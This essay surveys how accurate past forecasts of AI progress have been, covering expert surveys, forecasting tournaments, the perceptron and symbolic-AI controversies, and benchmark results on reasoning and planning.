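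In 2016, experts were much too cautious about AI progress in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so this result doesn't directly test the Putnam forecasts, but it makes the 2016 forecast of 2051 look decades too late and the 2022 forecast of 2027 look reasonable.

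The 2022 survey is still hard to grade fairly. Half of its median dates fall in 2027, and until then forecasts that were too late will have had more chance to be proved wrong than forecasts that were too early. Its dates for Angry Birds (2024) and StarCraft (2025) have already passed. If the best human players still beat AI at these games, the survey predicted those milestones too early, its first errors of that kind.

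### Forecasting contests before ChatGPT

Surveys usually don't pay respondents for accuracy, but in 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts did not systematically overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

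That result combines two opposite errors. Forecasters underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers published. The crowd looked about right only in total, which is a reason for caution about the even split that Alexander found in the 2016 survey. Prieto warns that some questions had little to do with AI's abilities. One set, for example, covered supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations and don't train models.

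The forecasts were also not very good. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is positive when a forecast does better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but the average across all the forecasts was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this kind on Metaculus. Accuracy didn't fall on questions with longer deadlines, though few of these ran beyond a couple of years.

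Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, compared different kinds of forecasters between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The actual scores fell in a range they had considered very unlikely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The experts may have learned faster from being wrong about their own subject.

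### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics between June and October 2022. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. Of the tournament's 172 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 that had answers by mid-2025.

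Four AI results surprised nearly everyone. The table shows the probability each group had given to each result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
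| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Answering 50% to all four would have earned a better score of 0.25. But the four mistakes are not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised the models' scores in every row. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement once was likely to do so every time.

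Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success doesn't show that extending trends would beat forecasters on questions about breakthroughs.

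The median of the group's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answer. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend. Taking a median removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's optimism and another's gloom, but not an error that most of the group shares. This is why it didn't correct either group's forecasts on the four AI results.

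The experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than the superforecasters', but this may not show that the experts understood AI better. Climate experts also expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide companies would capture directly from the air was almost twice the superforecasters' and 60 times the actual amount. Experts in both fields may simply tend to be optimistic about technology, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

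Participants' short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term views to trust, as the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. All the correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were close to zero. This comparison concerned risk and not dates for AGI, and 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, may be too few to identify the best forecasters. A more relevant test will be the tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

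### A good year for people who expected fast progress

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 for the website AI Digest. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were close to the results. They were much more optimistic than most panels, and half expected HLMI by 2030. According to Epoch AI, AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most of those who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less.

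| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

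The table makes some of these forecasts look more impressive than they were. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. About two thirds of the forecasters answered after that, so they were predicting further gains when scores had already jumped. Many people would still have doubted that another jump would follow.

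Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it to that level.

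Benchmark scores don't settle when HLMI will arrive, as in the dispute between Lifland and Erdil. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, such accurate benchmark forecasts would mean the world is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. But in the same survey, people who expected HLMI later than 2030 were only slightly more accurate than people who expected it by then, and the difference could easily be chance.

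Three of the AI Futures Project staff who shared their names ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard. Each did worst on a question where they had overestimated progress, which was about SWE-bench for one of them and RE-Bench for the other two.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's expert panel has been too cautious at least once. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked the panel to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

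The error is smaller than it sounds because the test had so few problems. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that there were 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the median forecast amounted to two. Before that, the four best models had solved one problem each, but three different ones between them. Five out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Forecasters were predicting the best score by any model, so a lucky run counts in full.

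LEAP's end-of-2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon also nearly came true months early. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the Mythos model.

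The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. At one doubling every four months, the rate that Kokotajlo adopted that April, it would pass six hours by the end of the year. The panel therefore seems to have expected progress to slow, or to have relied on an older, slower trend. One strong model doesn't prove them wrong about the trend, but after its release their forecast allowed for very little growth in the remaining seven months.

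Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. In 2022 they had given all four AI results lower probabilities than the experts had, but they now expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They may have learned from their earlier errors, or the two panels may just have been different people. Either way, the 2022 forecasts are outdated evidence for assuming that superforecasters always predict slower progress.

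### When forecasters expected too much

The clearest overestimates in the 2016 survey were about games and robots. Levermore found that AI had progressed more slowly in these areas than the experts predicted, and more quickly in writing text and code. Researchers in 2016 had recently seen a program beat a champion at Go, so it was natural to expect StarCraft and Angry Birds to follow soon. Robots are also harder to train because developers can't download experience of folding clothes the way they download text. A forecaster who noticed only the underestimates since 2022 and moved every date earlier would have made these errors worse.

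Heads of AI companies have tended to predict dates that are too early. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. A few weeks after that deadline, Hassabis said at Davos that AI was "nowhere near" human level. Musk's statement can't be given a Brier score because "increasingly likely" could mean 30% or 90%. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The deadline for that forecast is the end of 2027.

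These public statements are also a biased sample, because journalists repeat the boldest forecasts and people forget the cautious ones that came true. A complete list gives a fairer picture. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades every forecast the yearly report has made since 2018. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed, a success rate of 57% if a partial success counts as half. However, the report's forecasters graded their own predictions and deliberately avoided safe ones. Because they gave no probabilities, nobody can tell whether 57% is better or worse than they should have expected.

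### Forecasting scores and judging methods

Most of these questions ask how high a score will go, and a forecaster can answer them well without understanding how AI works. Suppose two researchers both predict a score of 40% on FrontierMath. One expects larger models to reach it, while the other thinks developers will need a new way of training models to reason. If the score turns out to be 40.7%, both forecasts will be counted as accurate, although the researchers disagree about whether scaling is enough. The XPT's trend algorithm did as well as the combined judgement of experts, even though it did not take methods into account.

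A bad forecast is just as hard to interpret. A participant in 2022 might have given Olympiad gold a 2% chance because she thought language models couldn't reason without a new training method. Reasoning models then reached gold within three years. She badly misjudged the timing, but she may have been right that a new training method was needed. Her error would count against her technical view only if she had said that language models couldn't reach gold even with such a method.

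Testing technical judgement directly requires asking forecasters to predict the method as well as the result. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using a test built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions ask whether a result will happen by a certain date. Others describe a problem and ask which of four approaches will solve it. One of these concerns opioid painkillers that don't slow breathing, and all four options sound plausible to a non-specialist.

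Human participants answered questions about 100 advances in AI, using background material that excluded anything published after the cutoff. They were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen. They picked the correct approach 67% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same material, scored 52.5% and 40% on the same two measures. People with some knowledge of AI therefore seem able to judge technical approaches much better than chance, at least over a year or two.

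There are several reasons to discount the 67%. Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the advances had happened. They told participants to skip any they recognised, but someone can half-remember a paper without realising it. The advances also came from papers that had become popular, so every question had a successful answer among its four options. A researcher choosing what to work on has no such guarantee, and the approach that eventually succeeds may be one nobody has thought of yet. GPT-4o is also a weak baseline. On ForecastBench, a test of general forecasting, several newer models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

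The multiple-choice format may matter most. Across all the sciences, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach from four options 79% of the time. When it had to propose its own, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched what scientists had done, though many were feasible. Wu and colleagues didn't give people this open-ended task. If people show a similar gap, they are much better at recognising a promising method than at naming one in advance, as researchers must do when interviewers ask them what AGI still needs.

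## Did earlier agreements about the right approach to AI hold up?

Judgements about methods take much longer to test than forecasts of benchmark scores, so the best evidence about them comes from history. The most famous case concerns the perceptron, an early neural network. By the early 1970s, the dominant view in American AI was that neural networks were a dead end. That view grew out of a correct mathematical result, but it was wrong, since today's leading models are neural networks.

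### What one layer of weights can't do

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with participants, describes his Mark 1 machine. It had a "retina" of 400 sensors and 512 association units, each with fixed connections to at most 40 of the sensors. Each of its eight output units multiplied the association units' signals by weights, added up the results, and fired if the total passed a threshold. Only these weights could change. Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of the weights would classify every example correctly, his training rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, didn't believe this at first, but it was true.

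Minsky then began to worry about what such a machine could not do. The simplest example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs directly, gives them weights *a* and *b*, and fires when the weighted total exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
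| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The second and third conditions together mean that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't find any that do.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. If the inputs have weights of 1 and the output unit's threshold is 0.5, a single active input gives a total of 1, so the output unit fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire.

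In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved a much more general result about parity, which is whether the number of active inputs is odd. XOR is the two-input case. A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit connects to every sensor on the retina, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations. Each of the Mark 1's units connected to 40 of its 400 sensors, so the machine could not compute the parity of its whole retina.

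They used the same contradiction as in XOR to prove a related result, that the machine cannot always tell whether a figure on the retina is all in one piece if each association unit sees only a small circle. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and changing either end alone would join them, but changing both ends would leave it in two pieces. When one end changes, the units there must add enough to the total to turn "no" into "yes". When both ends change, the machine adds both amounts, so the total is even higher and the machine answers "yes", although the correct answer is "no".

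These proofs were a narrow argument against scaling. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. He was right that a bigger machine of the same design would do no better on parity.

### How a theorem became a verdict

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with several trained layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to such networks, and stated their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing.

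In a 1970 review, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that Minsky and Papert treated the single-layer machine as the final structure, while perceptron researchers regarded it as a "temporary handhold". He added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Rosenblatt had written repeatedly about his machine's trouble with connected figures. The two sides therefore agreed on much of what the perceptron couldn't do, but disagreed about whether a better version was possible.

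Papert later said that *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Marvin Minsky, had shown much less than people thought. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he wrote that more than half of the book described surprising things that perceptrons *can* do, and he blamed the misunderstanding on a culture that wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine. But he also admitted to some hostility, and to wanting to stop funding and effort from going into applications he considered misleading. Olazaran points out that Papert had a reason to play down the book's role by then, because neural networks were fashionable again.

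Neural-network research was in crisis by the mid-1960s. That doesn't fit well with the usual story, examined in a 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand, that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) brought on an "AI winter" of about fifteen years. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up the work in 1966 when the funding ran out, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt kept working, but his main sponsor could offer only about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was giving symbolic AI far more. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

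The people best able to answer the book had therefore mostly left the field before it came out. This made the agreement look stronger than it was, since a count of AI researchers in 1975 would have left out many who had once disagreed. The agreement was also mainly American. Researchers elsewhere worked on neural networks during the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

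In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their approach. But if funders had stopped supporting a rival approach, its absence was weak evidence that it couldn't work.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the verdict against neural networks resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own system for allocating money and authority. The funding history supports him, but his method makes it hard to reach any other conclusion. In his earlier thesis, he holds that the winning side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and so can't be its cause. Yet the critics of neural networks had better evidence on one important point. An ordinary computer program could easily compute parity, and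 nobody had a good way to train a network with hidden units. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, still thought two decades later that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

### Training the hidden units

Researchers had known since at least 1961 that hidden units would solve problems like XOR, but training them was difficult. When the output is wrong, it isn't obvious which hidden unit caused the error. A perceptron's units either fire or don't, so a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

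Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, gets around this by using units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A tiny change to any weight then changes the error slightly, so training can adjust every weight, including those that lead into hidden units. Papert described an experiment in which such a network learned XOR after 2,232 repetitions. In each repetition, the network received one of the four pairs of inputs and then feedback on whether its answer was right. He wondered whether people should be impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly, and he still thought the claims for the new networks were seriously exaggerated.

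Minsky and Papert thought that someone might discover a "powerful convergence theorem" for networks with several layers. Backpropagation has no such theorem, because it isn't generally guaranteed to find the best possible weights. Their theorems are still true, but their judgement that the extension to several layers was sterile was wrong, because backpropagation worked in practice.

The experts' diagnosis was therefore much better than their verdict. Both sides knew that single-layer machines were too weak and that the field needed a way to train hidden layers. Someone who accepted the diagnosis in 1969 but ignored the verdict would have looked for the right thing, though the solution took 17 years to become well known.

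### Symbolic AI and its critics

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982), Newell described how symbolic AI had separated from rival approaches. In a passage that Olazaran quotes from the published version, he wrote that the separation was essentially complete by 1965. For the next two decades, most of the field's money and prestige went to symbolic AI's rule-based programs.

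The approach had its greatest commercial success in the 1980s with expert systems. An expert system stores rules taken from specialists, such as "if the engine turns over but doesn't start, check the fuel", and chains them together to reach a conclusion. In October 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year, $850 million computing programme that emphasised AI of this kind, and the United States and Britain soon started their own programmes.

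Expert systems worked in narrow fields, and some saved companies a lot of money. But specialists couldn't put everything they knew into rules, and each new rule could interfere with the old ones. Olazaran notes that symbolic AI did less well at recognising speech and images and at common-sense reasoning. The market for expert systems shrank at the end of the 1980s, and the Japanese project ended without reaching its most ambitious goals.

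The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted trouble like this in 1965. He argued that people don't understand a situation by applying rules to separate facts. A person who hears "the box is in the pen" knows from the context whether the pen is for writing or for animals, but a rule for choosing the right context would itself need a context. AI researchers mostly dismissed him as an outsider. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions in detail, including Dreyfus's criticism and the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped for significant progress in a single summer.

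Dreyfus was largely right that hand-written rules would not capture common sense. He was less reliable about what particular machines could do. He had scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost to one. His argument was also weaker against machines that learn from examples, because nobody has to write rules for them. Like Minsky and Papert, he had found a real limit of one method, which readers could easily mistake for a limit of computers.

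Another outsider, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets longer. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100 sequences to examine after two steps and ten billion after ten. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones for this reason. He recommended that work on automation stay close to engineering and work on the brain stay close to psychology and neurobiology, which left little room for AI as a field of its own. Britain then cut funding, mostly for robotics.

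The critic was also right about the combinatorial explosion, which faster computers alone could not overcome in a game as large as Go. AlphaGo eventually overcame it by combining search with neural networks that chose which moves were worth examining. Most of the symbolic researchers of 1973 had given up on neural networks.

### Doubts about deep learning before 2012

Neural networks went out of favour again in the 1990s and 2000s. Many machine-learning researchers preferred methods such as the support vector machine. Like a neural network, it learns a boundary between classes, but an algorithm can reliably find the best solution to its training problem. These researchers feared that a deep (many-layered) network would get stuck at poor weights from which every small change increased the error. The training signal could also fade as it passed back through the layers. If each layer multiplies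 the signal by a quarter, about a millionth of it is left after ten layers.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly all leading work on image recognition used deep networks.

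The sceptics were again partly right, because deep networks trained with the data, hardware and techniques of the 1990s often performed badly. The winning network was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, ran on two graphics processors and used a type of unit that weakened the training signal much less. The sceptics were wrong to expect the difficulties to last. It is hard to know how many researchers expected this, because the best-known accounts come from the people who turned out to be right.

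### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that "general methods that leverage computation" have proved the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. He attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. A researcher with a three-year project assumes that computing power will stay the same, and the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, the available computation grows enormously, and a method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

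If Sutton is right, agreement among experts is biased in a predictable direction. People who have spent years building knowledge into their systems will tend to think such knowledge is necessary and to underestimate simpler methods. Many supporters of scaling cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" for this reason, although he doubts that language models lead to AGI.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). One good objection to Sutton is that the winning systems still relied on human knowledge, which had moved into their design. The 2012 network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters at every position in a picture. Its designers chose this because they knew that a cat is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. People had also labelled all the training photographs.

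The perceptron only partly fits Sutton's lesson. More computation alone would not have enabled the Mark 1 to learn parity, because someone first had to work out how to train hidden units. Sutton could answer that backpropagation is the kind of general method he means, and it did prevail once computers were fast enough. But a funder in 1970 who fully believed the lesson would still not have known which general method to support. Symbolic search also benefits from faster computers, and it was the main method Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997.

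### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examines predictions of when human-level AI would arrive rather than which method would produce it. It uses a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of when AI would arrive with 33 from non-experts. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 34% of expert predictions and 39% of the others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had put AI a similar distance in the future. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Only 12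 of 55 predictions were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

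Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the data are very sparse. Researchers working on AGI were about as optimistic as futurists, and other AI researchers were less optimistic than those two groups but more optimistic than everyone else. This doesn't show which group was most accurate. The preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years still appears in every group except "others", but it is much weaker among other AI researchers than among people who had chosen to work on AGI.

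The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1980 that AI would arrive in 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to be mostly short forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala give a better argument for doubting expert dates. They argue that experts do well at tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. They add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea.

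### Agreements that nobody remembers

People retell the failures because they make good stories. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky predicting a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. The quotation became famous, although Minsky denied having said it. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writes that AI insiders wrote most histories of the field, usually from a narrowly American point of view.

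In the early 1970s, the British researcher Donald Michie asked dozens of computer scientists when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Most apparently expected it to take until after 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to have counted the whole survey as one prediction, giving it the same weight as one enthusiast's remark. But MIRI, the research institute whose staff compiled the database before the institute changed its name, warns that most surveys of experts on AI dates suffer from strong sampling bias.

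Other agreements about methods held up too. By the 1990s, speech researchers largely agreed that systems which learn statistics from recordings beat hand-written rules about sounds, and neural networks later strengthened that conclusion. Researchers were also right to agree that the obstacle for neural networks was training hidden layers, but people remember the argument over whether anyone could overcome it.

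Expert agreement can look much less reliable than it was when historians write more about failures than successes. Suppose researchers reached 100 agreements about methods, of which 80 were right and 20 wrong. If historians write about half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones, readers will hear of ten failures and four successes. They will conclude that experts are wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

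To count fairly, a researcher would have to choose the agreements before looking at how they turned out. The researcher could take every survey, textbook and major review from, say, 1965, 1985 and 2005 and list each claim about methods that most experts accepted at the time. Each entry would need to include how many people held the claim, how many of them had tested it themselves, and whether it concerned a present weakness, a permanent limit or a predicted date. Graders who didn't know how popular a claim had been could then decide whether it was right. The graders would also need to treat related claims as one, since the verdict on perceptrons and the confidence in symbolic AI largely reflected the same judgment about which approach would work.

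## What became of the abilities said to be out of reach?

Since about 2020, critics have said that language models can't reason, plan, search or keep learning from experience. These claims are recent enough to check against published tests. By late 2026, the best models could solve most of the problems that critics had first used to show a lack of reasoning and planning, mainly because developers had changed their training methods. Developers had made much less progress on getting models to keep learning from experience.

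### Reasoning

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and break down on others. In Communications of the ACM, he traces the argument to a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way the standard neural networks of the time couldn't. After listening to made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga", the infants noticed when sentences made of new syllables broke the pattern. Marcus repeated the argument in 2018 and in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

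Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group based a similar claim on how the models work. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2024) points out that a language model takes the same time to produce each token. When asked for only a yes or no on whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it answers a very hard case as quickly as an easy one, so it can't be working the answer out. But a model that writes intermediate steps first can spend more tokens, and therefore more computation, on the harder case. The paper mentions this in a footnote and replies that it changes the original prompt or training. Reasoning models, which arrived seven months later, write intermediate steps in this way.

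Two tests show how much these models have improved. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver must work out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported a score of about 95% in September 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, which OpenAI reports as 98%.

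OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model in 2024, so both rises came from improving reasoning models, not from inventing them. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what its users intend), but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether larger models alone would have been enough.

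They also don't show that models reason reliably on problems of every size. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes tests whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. In one, a model had to choose the next step of a proof from several branches, and it had to look far enough ahead to tell which branch led to the conclusion. Accuracy fell sharply once the required lookahead passed a certain length. Some models still answered a fair share correctly beyond that length, but guessing is correct half the time with two branches and a quarter of the time with four.

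Marcus's 2025 article responded to an Apple paper that found a similar collapse on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Critics of that paper replied that the researchers had forbidden tools and limited the length of the answers. One model that had called a puzzle impossible solved it once it could use tools. A tower of ten discs needs at least 1,023 moves, and most people would make a mistake writing them all out from memory. The collapse is good evidence that models become unreliable on long problems, but it doesn't show that they weren't reasoning on the shorter ones.

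### Planning

Kambhampati's group also built the best-known test of planning, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which borrows problems from competitions for planning programs. Its main example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges coloured blocks one at a time. In one problem, the red block sits on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan takes yellow off orange, puts it down, picks up orange and stacks it on red. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table first, which wasn't necessary. Its plan still counted as correct because a checking program confirmed that every move was legal and that the plan reached the goal.

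A model might pass such a test by remembering similar problems. An article in Communications of the ACM compares the test to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which reveals something about a candidate only if she hasn't heard it before. PlanBench therefore includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "unstack" might become "feast". The logic stays the same, so the new words make no difference to an ordinary planning program.

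By 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues had concluded that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They also found that letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers made it worse at graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, because it failed to recognise correct answers and passed over them. They recommended a system called LLM-Modulo, in which the language model suggests plans and separate programs check them.

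*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested older models and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems. Its 360 newly generated tasks came from eight domains of a planning competition and included Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

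| System | Test | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 600 small problems | 34% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 600 small problems | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 600 small problems | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 360 competition tasks | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 competition tasks | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 360 competition tasks | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 competition tasks | 68% | 64% |
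| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 360 competition tasks | 65% | 65% |

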